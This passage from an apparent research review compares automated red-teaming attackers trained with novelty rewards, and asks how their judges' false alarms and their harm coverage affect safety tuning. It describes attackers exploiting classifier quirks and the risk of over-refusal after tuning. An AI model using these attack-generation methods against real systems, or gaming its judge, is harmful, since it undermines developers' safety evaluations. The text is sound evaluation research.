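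The paper's examples suggest why plain reinforcement learning lost so much. The attacker it trained kept generating questions about the same anatomical word, and the target's garbled definitions scored as high as 99%. When nearly all the attacks are copies, a second classifier that disagrees with the first about one will disagree about almost all of them. A varied attacker loses less from any single disagreement, so part of its advantage may come from spreading its attacks over many of the judge's quirks as well as many of the target's real failures.

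The second classifier is also an uncertain standard. Its name suggests that it was built for Danish, but the attacks were in English. The rise in success at the lowest targets shows that it flagged responses the first classifier had passed, and without human labels we can't tell which classifier was right.

The same paper prints 18 examples of attacks on two safety-tuned Llama models. In all six from plain reinforcement learning, the model refuses, for example by declining to define an insult or to provide pictures, yet the classifier scored these refusals between 64% and 83%. The other two attackers drew more varied replies, including a playful one about a pig and a sarcastic one about zombies, which both scored 99%. Few readers would call either harmful. Differences in success rate on these targets may therefore depend as much on the classifier as on the attackers.

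### What thresholds and readability checks can do

*DiveR-CT* attributes the smaller losses to its constraint on harm, which requires enough harm on average and otherwise rewards variety. It argues that continually raising scores makes little sense because classifiers are imperfect, and people might find a lower-scoring response more toxic than a higher-scoring one.

In the library example, suppose real leaks score 0.85 and the harmless reply about the gardener scores 0.97. With a KL penalty and a β of 0.05, the optimal attacker multiplies the odds of asking the gardener question, rather than one that draws a real leak, by exp(0.12 / 0.05), or about 11. If every score above 0.5 counted equally, the factor would be 1, and the attacker would not favour the judge's mistake. The constraint in *DiveR-CT* only approximates this, because a higher score still raises the average.

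A threshold can't separate a real leak from a false alarm when both pass it. If the leak is familiar and the gardener question is new, the gardener question earns the higher novelty reward. And if a well-defended target hardly ever fails, false alarms may be the only way for the attacker to reach the required harm score.

Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily help. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, one judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, the same as the human labels, and a kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.65. Counting only scores of 5 lowered the success rate to 1.3% and the kappa to 0.31. The matching rate at the lower threshold is misleading, because the judge often counted different responses as successes than the human labelers did.

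The gibberish penalty guards against a different kind of false alarm, in which the prompt is nonsensical. For this penalty, Hong and colleagues use a classifier that covers everything from random letters and jumbled words to sentences with bad grammar.

This defence has two limits. First, the gibberish classifier also makes mistakes, which the attacker can learn to exploit. Four of the 14 published prompts for Llama 2 are long, ungrammatical rambles. Second, even a perfect gibberish classifier would have let the other ten through, because they are mostly readable and the mistake came later, when the toxicity classifier scored the reply.

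### Replacing the judge during training

To test how much their results depended on the judge used in training, Song and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with StrongREJECT, another automated scorer, and retrained the attacker. They used the same 30 intents as in their other ablations.

| Judge in training | Attacks that succeed | Intents with at least one success | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
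| StrongREJECT | 72.7% | 93.3% | 0.249 |

The results are similar, and the researchers conclude that the method isn't tied to one judge. The test is stronger because the HarmBench classifier decided which attacks succeeded in both cases. An attacker that had learned only the quirks of GPT-4.1-mini or StrongREJECT should have done poorly under this third judge, especially since it raised few false alarms when compared with human labels.

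The design of the reward probably helps too, because the harm score is multiplied by how closely the response matches the intent the attacker was given. A confused reply about cats would score near zero for any of the listed harms. A toxicity classifier that is given only the reply can't compare it with an intent.

Even so, all three judges are automated and could make some of the same errors, such as rating a detailed but useless answer as harmful. Song and colleagues report no human check of the verdicts.

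Such a check need not cover every response. If a run produces 5,000 flagged responses and people confirm 120 of a random 200, about 3,000 of the 5,000 are probably really harmful. Variety makes the false alarms harder to remove. If an attacker repeats one prompt whose response the judge wrongly flags, a person can read that response once and discard every copy, but they would have to find 2,000 different false alarms one at a time.

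## Do novelty rewards widen the coverage of harmful behaviour?

Even after people remove the false alarms, a varied set of attacks may expose only one kind of harm. A thousand very different questions that all get the library's chatbot to give away endings reveal only one fault. Hong and colleagues aimed to cover more of the prompts that make a target fail, but the range of failures matters more to a developer deciding what to fix.

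### What would count as proof

Beutel and colleagues write that red teaming methods are hard to compare because they make different assumptions about which attacks are worth finding, and that the field still needs consistent measures of variety. To show that a novelty reward uncovers more kinds of harm, a comparison would need to do the following:

- Count harms by kind. People or a classifier would sort the harmful responses into categories, chosen before anyone sees the attacks, and count how many categories each attacker reached.
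- Compare attackers at equal numbers. An attacker that sends more prompts, or succeeds more often, has more chances to reach a new category.
- Use a measure that was not part of the training reward. An attacker trained to lower its Self-BLEU score will probably have a low Self-BLEU score, whether or not it finds new harms.
- Estimate how much remains unfound. Twelve kinds of harm would be nearly complete coverage of a target that has 13, and poor coverage of one that has 200.

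Researchers also have to decide which attacks to count. Suppose the library's attacker spends the first half of training on endings and the second half on borrowers' names. It has covered both faults over the whole run, but the finished attacker may ask only for names. Hong and colleagues count every prompt written during training. This suits testers who keep all the attacks, but those who plan to reuse the attacker on another chatbot need to know what the finished version writes.

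### Rarefaction

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare samples of different sizes. If they catch 2,000 insects in one forest and 200 in another, the larger catch will usually contain more species, even if the second forest has more species overall. Rarefaction corrects for this by estimating how many species a random 200 of the 2,000 insects would contain. Song and colleagues apply the same procedure to successful attacks.

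Suppose an attacker has N successes, of which Nᵢ expose harm of kind i. A random n of those successes will contain, on average, this many kinds:

Σ [ 1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n) ]

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N, and the sum is over all kinds. The fraction is the probability that none of the n chosen successes belongs to kind i, so 1 minus the fraction is the probability that at least one does.

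Suppose two attackers test the library's chatbot and get these results:

| Failure | Successes of attacker A | Successes of attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives away an ending | 12 | 2 |
| Names a borrower | 6 | 2 |
| Invents a book | 1 | 1 |
| Insults the reader | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 5 |

A found four kinds of failure and B found three, but B is ahead when both are compared at five successes. Five of A's successes, chosen at random, would include an ending with a probability of 0.996, a borrower's name with a probability of 0.87, and an invented book and an insult with a probability of 0.25 each. That is 2.4 kinds on average, compared with B's three. With so few successes, the difference could easily be luck.

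Comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes shows how varied the successes are, but not how many queries they took. If A and B each sent 100 prompts, a tester limited to 100 queries should prefer A, because it found more kinds of failure. A novelty reward can lower the success rate, so it could lead an attacker to find more kinds of failure for a given number of successes but fewer for a given number of queries. A full comparison would therefore report both.

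### Estimating what remains unfound

Kinds of failure found only once give a clue to how many kinds are still missing. Two of A's 20 successes, the invented book and the insult, are the only ones of their kind. If A had stopped one success earlier, it would have had a 2 in 20 chance of missing one of these kinds. This reasoning, known as the Good–Turing estimate, suggests that A's next success has about a 10% chance of exposing a new kind of failure.

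The overlap between two attackers' findings gives another estimate of how many kinds of failure remain unfound. Suppose one attacker finds 20 kinds and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second attacker found half of what the first one found. If it also found about half of all kinds of failure, its 15 are half of a total of about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five remain unfound.

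Both estimates can be far too low. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the attacker keeps drawing attacks in the same way, but an attacker changes during training. The overlap estimate assumes that the two attackers search independently, but attackers trained with the same judge probably miss many of the same things. Neither method can detect a harm that the judge never flags.

### Many prompts, one kind of harm

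Against Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the curiosity attacker found about 100 times as many distinct successful prompts as the baselines did with the same number of queries. This is good evidence that the novelty reward widened the range of successful wordings.

Hong and colleagues' results give little evidence about whether novelty rewards uncover more kinds of harm, because the judge scored only toxicity and the main measures of variety were also training rewards. They chose toxicity because red teaming studies often use it, and they say their method would work with any other score. They do not estimate how many effective prompts their method missed, although they describe the ideal method as one that would find them all.

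*Active Attacks* comes closest to testing coverage by harm category. Many of the curiosity attacker's prompts fell into the same few categories even though their embeddings were varied. This is evidence against the idea that prompts with more distant embeddings cover a wider variety of harms.

The paper's variety score, the share of prompt pairs in different categories, is a poor guide to how many categories an attacker reached. If an attacker divides its prompts evenly between two categories, half of all pairs differ. If another puts 70% of its prompts in one category and 5% in each of six others, 49.5% of pairs differ. The scores are almost equal, although the first attacker reached two categories and the second reached seven. Rarefaction would distinguish the two attackers as the number of successes grew.

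Independent researchers have also compared the curiosity method with *DiveR-CT*, which replaces the fixed weight on harm with a required average level of harm. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt both methods and three others using the same version of PPO, because small implementation details can change PPO's results considerably. A difference between two published methods may therefore come from the code.

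They also changed how to score novelty. A score recorded during training compares a prompt only with the prompts before it, so the library attacker's first quiz looks new even if 10,000 more quizzes follow. Zheng and colleagues therefore rescore every prompt at the end of training as

−log ρ(x)

where ρ(x) is the density of prompts around x, estimated from its nearest neighbours. If one region ends up ten times as crowded as another, prompts there score lower by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. To rate an attacker overall, they multiply each prompt's novelty by its toxicity and add up the products, leaving out gibberish and prompts below a toxicity threshold.

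Zheng and colleagues report that *DiveR-CT* did better than the curiosity method, which supports the ranking in the *DiveR-CT* paper. But the judge was again a hate speech detector, and the attacker could write at most ten tokens per prompt. An attacker could reach a high total with thousands of differently worded insults, so the result concerns variety within one kind of harm.

### Resemblance to human-written questions

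*DiveR-CT* measures how closely each attacker's prompts resemble the harmful questions in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset that the paper describes as manually curated. If its writers covered many kinds of harm, one might expect an attacker with wide coverage to share more of their language.

The paper measures resemblance with BLEU and MS-Jaccard. BLEU is high when the word sequences in an attack also occur in the dataset. MS-Jaccard compares how often each sequence occurs in the attacks and in the dataset, and is 1 when the frequencies are identical. The table gives MS-Jaccard for pairs of words.

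| Attacker | ASR | BLEU | MS-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.885 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 1 | 0.868 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| Constraint, h = 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Constraint, h = 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.070 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Constraint, h = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.067 | 0.030 |
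| Untrained | 0.001 | 0.170 | 0.106 |

At the highest success rates, the constrained attacker leads the curiosity attacker by only 0.010 in BLEU, with errors of 0.006 and 0.004 on the two scores. At lower success rates, it leads by 0.030, which is clearly larger than the errors. *DiveR-CT* concludes that its attacks are closer to those of experts in both quality and variety.

The untrained attacker's results make this conclusion hard to accept. Its prompts resemble the human questions far more than any trained attacker's prompts do, yet almost none succeed. The paper sets this result aside because the success rate is too low for a fair comparison. A simpler explanation is that the measures mostly detect ordinary phrasing, which the untrained model still uses and training gradually distorts.

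Another weakness of BLEU as a measure of coverage is that an attacker could get an excellent score by copying one question from the dataset a thousand times. MS-Jaccard would penalise those copies, but it still compares words, and questions in two collections can share most of their common word pairs while asking for quite different things. Sorting the human questions and each attacker's questions by kind of harm would show how many of the human categories each attacker had reached.

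### Changing the judge

*DiveR-CT* does report a new kind of harm in a separate experiment. The researchers replaced their hate speech classifier with Llama Guard 2, a safety model from Meta that covers more subjects and divides them into finer categories. They then retrained all three attackers against the same small target, GPT2-alpaca, and matched their success rates at 84% to 86%.

With the new judge, the constrained attacker produced attacks related to cybersecurity, which the researchers had not seen in their main experiments. The attacks they highlight as inventive in those experiments mostly request jokes, satire or sarcasm. These are new ways to get offensive text, but they expose no new kind of harm.

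The likely reason is that a hate speech classifier gives a low score to a response about breaking into computers. Even if the attacker wrote a prompt that produced such a response by chance, training would not reinforce it. A novelty reward would change this only briefly, because it fades as the attacker repeats the subject. The judge therefore limits which harms an attacker can learn to find, even with a reward for variety.

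A broader judge was apparently not enough by itself to widen coverage. *DiveR-CT* reports that plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity reward, trained with the same Llama Guard 2, kept finding attacks like those they had found before. The curiosity attacker's prompts were much more varied by embedding, with a Vendi score for meaning of 0.070, compared with 0.010 for plain reinforcement learning and 0.110 for the constrained attacker. If these scores are again shares of 1,000 attacks, the curiosity attacker had about seven times as many distinct meanings as the plain one. It still did not reach the new category.

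This result is interesting but weakly supported. The paper gives a few example attacks and doesn't say how many such attacks there were or in how many runs they appeared. If one run came across the subject early and the others didn't, the difference could be luck. Llama Guard 2 distinguishes between categories of harm, so the researchers could have counted how many categories each attacker reached in the same number of successful attacks. They mention such classifiers only as a way to spread future attacks more evenly over known subjects.

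### Strategies counted at equal successes

Song and colleagues come closer to the standard, although they count strategies instead of harms. They replayed the attacks that their CoFiBreak attacker had generated for Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged, on three commercial models.

They counted strategies using a list of 397 from the Déjà Vu collection. The training reward used a different list with only seven broad entries. For each message in a successful attack, an embedding model found the 20 closest entries on the long list, and GPT-4o-mini selected those that applied, quoting the words that justified each choice. They counted each strategy once per successful conversation, however many messages used it.

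Song and colleagues then put each attacker's successes in 80 random orders and averaged the number of different strategies found up to each success, which approximates the rarefaction formula by sampling. They compared CoFiBreak with five other attackers, including SEMA, the strong attacker trained only for success. The success rates below are for single attempts on HarmBench's intents, and the last column compares CoFiBreak and SEMA at the same number of successes.

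| Target | Success, CoFiBreak | Success, SEMA | Strategies found by CoFiBreak for each one found by SEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 5.7% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 47.8% | 2.0 |

Matching the number of successes matters for the first two models because CoFiBreak succeeded about twice as often as SEMA, and those extra successes alone could have raised its count of strategies. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, SEMA succeeded slightly more often than CoFiBreak but still used half as many strategies when the number of successes was matched.

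This is good evidence that rewarding variety can widen the range of successful strategies. The list, the labelling model and the targets all differ from those used in training, so the attacker could not have learned the quirks of the test. CoFiBreak also stayed ahead of the other four attackers for as long as they had successes to compare. However, the published ratios cover only SEMA, which had no reward for variety and should be the easiest to beat. The count also leaves out Crescendo, which succeeded more often than SEMA on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a higher variety score.

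The ratios also depend on how the list divides strategies. Song and colleagues used all 397 entries without merging similar ones, so an attacker could score higher by using several nearly identical strategies. Some entries describe what an attacker requests as well as how, such as one that covers requests for suppliers of illegal goods. These entries mix strategy with intent, although every attacker in the comparison received the same intents.

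Because the intents were fixed in advance, the result cannot show that CoFiBreak finds new kinds of harm. In the library example, this is like finding twice as many ways to get an ending from the chatbot without learning that it also reveals borrowers' names. Finding more strategies is still useful for evaluation, because an attacker that uses few strategies could miss weaknesses that matter for a particular model. The most successful strategies differed between the three models, and the ten most common made up only about half of all uses.

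Song and colleagues left Hong's curiosity attacker out of their comparison because it chooses what to attack as part of its search, so they could not apply it directly to a test that assigns an intent to each attack. That freedom might allow a curiosity attacker to find a harm that nobody has listed, but it also makes its coverage harder to compare with that of other attackers.

### Goals kept out of training

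*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a paper from NVIDIA, measures success separately for each kind of harm. It argues that testers should list their goals explicitly and report a success rate for each one. Otherwise, an attacker trained with a general safety classifier might learn to provoke only swearing, and its overall success rate would not reveal that it never provoked the many other harms the classifier recognises.

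The goals came from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, and some were held out of training. Many of the held-out goals involve harms that safety datasets rarely cover. For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a list of yes-or-no questions for the judge. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, received a goal with one example and one disguise. On the held-out goals, garak's own detectors, rather than the training judge, determined whether an attack had succeeded.

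Training without any reward for variety raised the attacker's average success from 34% to 85% on the training goals and from 21% to 29% on held-out goals. So an attacker can learn something that carries over to unfamiliar kinds of harm, provided that someone names them. For some held-out goals, success peaked before the end of training and then fell, possibly because the attacker was becoming too specialised in the goals it had trained on.

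The researchers then added a reward for variety, with mixed results. In one configuration, the attacker trained for one pass through the data against another copy of Qwen3-8B. Success fell slightly on the training goals but rose on the held-out goals, and the successful attacks were more varied than those of the untrained model. In another configuration, the attacker trained for three passes against Gemma-3-12b-it, with settings close to the best ones found without the variety reward. Training collapsed, and the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

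The two configurations differ in the target, the judge and the length of training, so the comparison does not show what caused the collapse. In both, the rewards for variety and success had equal weight, and the researchers lacked the resources to try other weights. They suggest further tuning might solve the problem.

This reward also works differently from Hong's. It compares each attack with a fixed set written by the untrained model and keeps no record of what the attacker has written since. An attacker could keep earning it by repeating one attack unlike anything in the set. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about novelty rewards. The researchers read the more varied attacker's attacks and could not identify any new features.

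Average success on held-out goals can also rise without coverage getting wider. Suppose an attacker succeeds half the time on four of ten such goals and never on the other six, for an average of 20%. If it improves to 75% on the same four, the average rises to 30%, but it can still provoke only four of the ten harms.

Some of NVIDIA's held-out goals scored zero both before and after training, partly because the test was faulty. The model that wrote the examples had changed the details of the goals so much that the attacker was pursuing something other than what the detector checked for. A zero in a table of harms may therefore mean that the target is safe, that the attacker is weak, or that the harm was not properly tested.

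## Does training on more varied attacks make a model safer?

Developers collect attacks partly to fix the target model, so researchers can also judge a set of attacks by how well a model resists new attacks after safety tuning on that set. They collect attacks with several methods and pair each attack with a refusal. They then train a separate copy of the target on each method's set and test each copy on attacks that were in none of the sets.

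Suppose the library trains one copy of its chatbot on 1,000 versions of the false claim to have read the book, and another copy on 1,000 varied attacks, including that claim, quizzes and requests for borrowers' names. Strangers then try to trick both copies. If the second copy gives away less, its training set probably covered more of the chatbot's faults.

This evidence about coverage is indirect because sets of attacks also differ in other ways. One set may be larger or contain more attacks that work. Its attacks may be harder to resist, so a model that learns to refuse them also refuses easier ones. The wording of the refusals may matter too. A model can also learn a lot from a narrow set. For example, the first copy of the chatbot might learn never to reveal an ending, however the reader asks.

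### Attacks from curiosity and from plain reinforcement learning

Two studies allow a useful comparison between attacks found with a curiosity reward and attacks found with plain reinforcement learning, and their results differ.

The earlier experiment, in *DiveR-CT*, targeted GPT2-alpaca, a model the size of GPT-2. The researchers kept attacks that the judge scored above 0.5 and paired each with a refusal chosen at random from 50 written by GPT-4 Turbo. They added two ordinary instructions for every refusal to preserve the model's general abilities. They tuned models this way on attacks from three training runs of each attacker, then tested them on three outside collections of attacks (AART, SAP and AdvBench).

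Tuning made the models more resistant. Attacks from the constrained attacker helped most, followed by those from the curiosity attacker and then plain reinforcement learning. The paper gives the results only as a chart, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

The amount of data does not explain this order. Each mix contained the same full set of ordinary instructions at the same ratio, so every model should have trained on the same number of refusals. The constrained and curiosity attackers also had almost equal success rates, at about 69%. *DiveR-CT* suggests that its attacks helped more because they covered a wider range, but they also had more ordinary wording. Ranking the three attackers by how closely their prompts resemble human-written questions, measured by BLEU score, gives the same order as the safety results. The constrained attacker's prompts may therefore have helped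 partly because they looked more like the test prompts.

*Active Attacks* (2025) repeated the comparison on four newer targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each tuning set paired 1,024 attacks with refusals that the target itself wrote when told to refuse. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after tuning, averaged over the four targets and three runs on each. The untrained attacker wrote its prompts after seeing five example attacks.

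| Attacks used for tuning | Plain reinforcement learning attacks | Curiosity attacks | GFlowNet attacks | *Active Attacks* prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| Untrained attacker | 72% | 49% | 81% | 83% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Curiosity reward | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| *Active Attacks* | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

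The last two columns give the fairest comparison between curiosity and plain reinforcement learning, because neither method generated those prompts. The model tuned on curiosity attacks let through slightly more GFlowNet attacks and slightly fewer of the attacks in the other column than the model tuned on plain reinforcement learning attacks. The standard deviations on these four figures range from 4 to 8 percentage points, so the novelty reward made no clear difference.

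The method was at a disadvantage in this test because its novelty reward used only embeddings and left out Hong and colleagues' reward for new wording. The method was also unreliable. Against Gemma 3, the untuned target resisted 33.3% of the curiosity attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. Two runs in which nearly every attack worked and one in which none did would give these figures. The failed run would have supplied 1,024 attacks that the target already resisted.

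The researchers also took the attacks found on the smallest target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and used them to tune nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the nine models, 26% of test attacks succeeded after tuning on curiosity attacks, 27% after tuning on attacks from plain reinforcement learning, and 25% after tuning on prompts from the untrained attacker, even though those prompts hardly ever worked on Qwen. The curiosity attacks had a clear advantage on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B. After tuning on the *Active Attacks* set, the average was 1%.

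### Variety, quantity or difficulty?

The large lead of the *Active Attacks* set cannot come from having more prompts, since all the sets were the same size. It also did not contain more attacks that worked, because its prompts succeeded against the untuned targets 89% of the time, less often than the GFlowNet prompts did.

Variety is a plausible explanation. On Qwen, the *Active Attacks* prompts covered six of Llama Guard 2's 11 harm categories, while all the published examples from the curiosity attacker are about breaking into or disabling computer networks. The curiosity prompts had fairly varied embeddings, so variety in embeddings alone seems to have given little protection.

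But the *Active Attacks* prompts may also have been harder to resist, because those from later rounds had to work on an already repaired target. Researchers could separate the two explanations by tuning one copy on varied attacks from the first round and another on equally varied attacks from later rounds, but the paper does not include such a test.

A 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues gives stronger evidence that variety makes a model safer. They tuned separate copies of Gemma-2b-it on 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers, paired with refusals that Gemma wrote, and then tried every attacker's prompts on every copy. The table covers four of the tuning sets. Its second column gives an estimate of how many prompts in each set worked on the untuned model, calculated as the attacker's success rate multiplied by 1,024.

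| Attacks used for tuning | Prompts in the set that worked | Success of untrained attacker | Success of GFlowNet stage | Success of GFlowNet and imitation stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | 12% | 85% |
| Untrained attacker | About 190 | 15% | 11% | 83% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | About 1,010 | 17% | 11% | 81% |
| GFlowNet stage | About 120 | 18% | 11% | 88% |
| GFlowNet and imitation stages | About 870 | 2% | 1% | 4% |

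Most of these comparisons are weak evidence about variety, because the sets differ so much in how many prompts worked. Training Gemma on the prompts from the GFlowNet stage barely protected it, even against that stage's attacker. Gemma already resisted almost nine in ten of those prompts, so most of the refusals it was trained on added nothing new.

The comparison between plain reinforcement learning and the full two-stage method is more useful, because both sets consisted mostly of prompts that worked, but those from plain reinforcement learning were almost identical. Training on them left the other attackers' success rates nearly unchanged, while training on the varied set cut all three to 4% or less. The drop included prompts from the untrained attacker, which contributed to neither set.

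Training on near-copies did help in *Active Attacks*, where tuning a model on attacks from plain reinforcement learning cut the success of GFlowNet attacks from 97% to 37%. The results may differ because the attackers repeated different kinds of prompts. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the repeated prompt worked on almost no other model, so it probably exploited a quirk of Gemma. The repeated prompts published in *Active Attacks* are ordinary questions about getting into a secure network. A model that learns to refuse those could plausibly refuse related requests too.

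Lee and colleagues also tested a set of curiosity attacks, but none of its prompts had worked on Gemma. The published results for that copy may also contain a mistake, because for both GFlowNet attackers they match the untuned model's results to two decimal places, including the standard deviations.

None of these experiments separates variety of strategy from variety of intent. To do that, researchers could tune one copy of the model on many strategies for a few intents and another on a few strategies for many intents, with equal numbers of working attacks. In the library example, the first copy could be tuned on 20 ways to ask for an ending, and the second on the false claim used to ask for endings, borrowers' names and staff passwords. Testing both copies on new strategies and new intents would show which kind of variety gives protection that carries over to new attacks.

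### How new are the new attacks?

Test prompts can be absent from the tuning set and still closely resemble it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, all the trained attackers started from a model fine-tuned on the same 3,003 harmful prompts from two public datasets, and the untrained attacker saw examples from those datasets. A model tuned on one attacker's prompts may therefore resist the other attackers' prompts but not attacks from a different source.

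Samvelyan and colleagues compared old attacks with a new search for attacks. They had collected 15 grids of prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B. They tuned the model on 12 of these grids, paired with refusals from a larger Llama model, and kept the other three for testing.

| Test | Success before tuning | Success after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from the three unused grids, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
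| The same 300 prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, a different automated attack, judged by Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| A new grid search against the tuned model | 92% | 39% |

When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search again on the tuned model, about two in five of the resulting prompts worked. Almost none of the unused prompts had worked on that model, but they came from the same search method as the training prompts and were fitted to the old model's weaknesses. The new search could target the weaknesses that remained. This result fits Wallace and colleagues' warning about adversaries who adapt.

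The result for PAIR is encouraging because PAIR refines each prompt for a particular request instead of filling a grid. However, PAIR succeeded only 14% of the time before tuning, so this was a weaker test. Samvelyan and colleagues did not tune a second copy of the model on less varied attacks, so their experiment shows that the data helped but not how much its variety contributed.

The low success rates in the two earlier tables probably overstate safety for the same reason. Those experiments tested the tuned models with prompts that the attackers had found before the final tuning, and did not let the attackers search again afterward. A better comparison would tune copies of one model on different sets of attacks, then run the same new search against each copy with the same number of queries.

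### Refusing harmless requests

Tuning a chatbot on attacks paired with refusals could make it refuse more harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. A chatbot that refuses every question will resist every attack, but it will be useless. None of these four studies tested its tuned models on harmless questions that resemble attacks.

Four papers tested whether tuning on varied attacks reduced a model's general ability, and they found little or no loss. Lee and colleagues' model lost at most 1.1 percentage points on any of six benchmarks. The largest loss in *Active Attacks* was 0.6 points, also on six benchmarks. Samvelyan and colleagues' model fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on school mathematics problems and from 41.2% to 40.5% on a broad test of knowledge. *DiveR-CT* reports generally no harm on four benchmarks.

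These tests are poor at detecting over-refusal. Most are multiple-choice tests of common sense or knowledge, which researchers often score by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. A model could do well on them and still refuse similar questions in conversation. The tests also include few questions that look dangerous.

The helpfulness score in Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment is the closest thing to a measure of over-refusal. A separate model rated answers to ordinary requests, and the average score fell only from 0.518 before tuning to 0.513 after. They attribute the drop to tuning on attacks alone and expect that adding helpful examples would prevent it. An average over many requests could still hide frequent refusals on a few sensitive subjects.

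The attacks published in *Active Attacks* include questions about how doctors treat tetanus, which Spanish laws forbid attacking people, and how to keep other users off one's own network. Llama Guard 2 placed each in a harm category. False alarms like these in the tuning set could teach the model to refuse harmless questions.

Some false alarms don't have this effect. When Lee and colleagues used a hate speech classifier to train an attacker against Llama 2, the classifier gave high scores to plain refusals. Adding the prompts that drew those refusals to a tuning set would mostly teach the model to keep refusing what it already refuses. A false alarm does more damage when the question is harmless and the target answered it properly. Variety could make these mistakes more damaging, because a varied set might teach the model to avoid harmless questions on many subjects, rather than the single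 question that a set of near-copies might teach it to avoid.

After tuning on the *Active Attacks* set, Llama-3.2-3B resisted every test attack in all three runs. The tuning may have thoroughly fixed the model's weaknesses, or it may have taught the model to refuse almost any question about crime, health or privacy. The paper's benchmark scores do not distinguish between these explanations because they cover only the Qwen target.

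The library could check this by asking each tuned chatbot harmless questions that resemble the attacks, such as what happens in the first chapter or how a reader can see their own list of loans. It could then compare how many attacks each chatbot resists with how many of these questions it answers.
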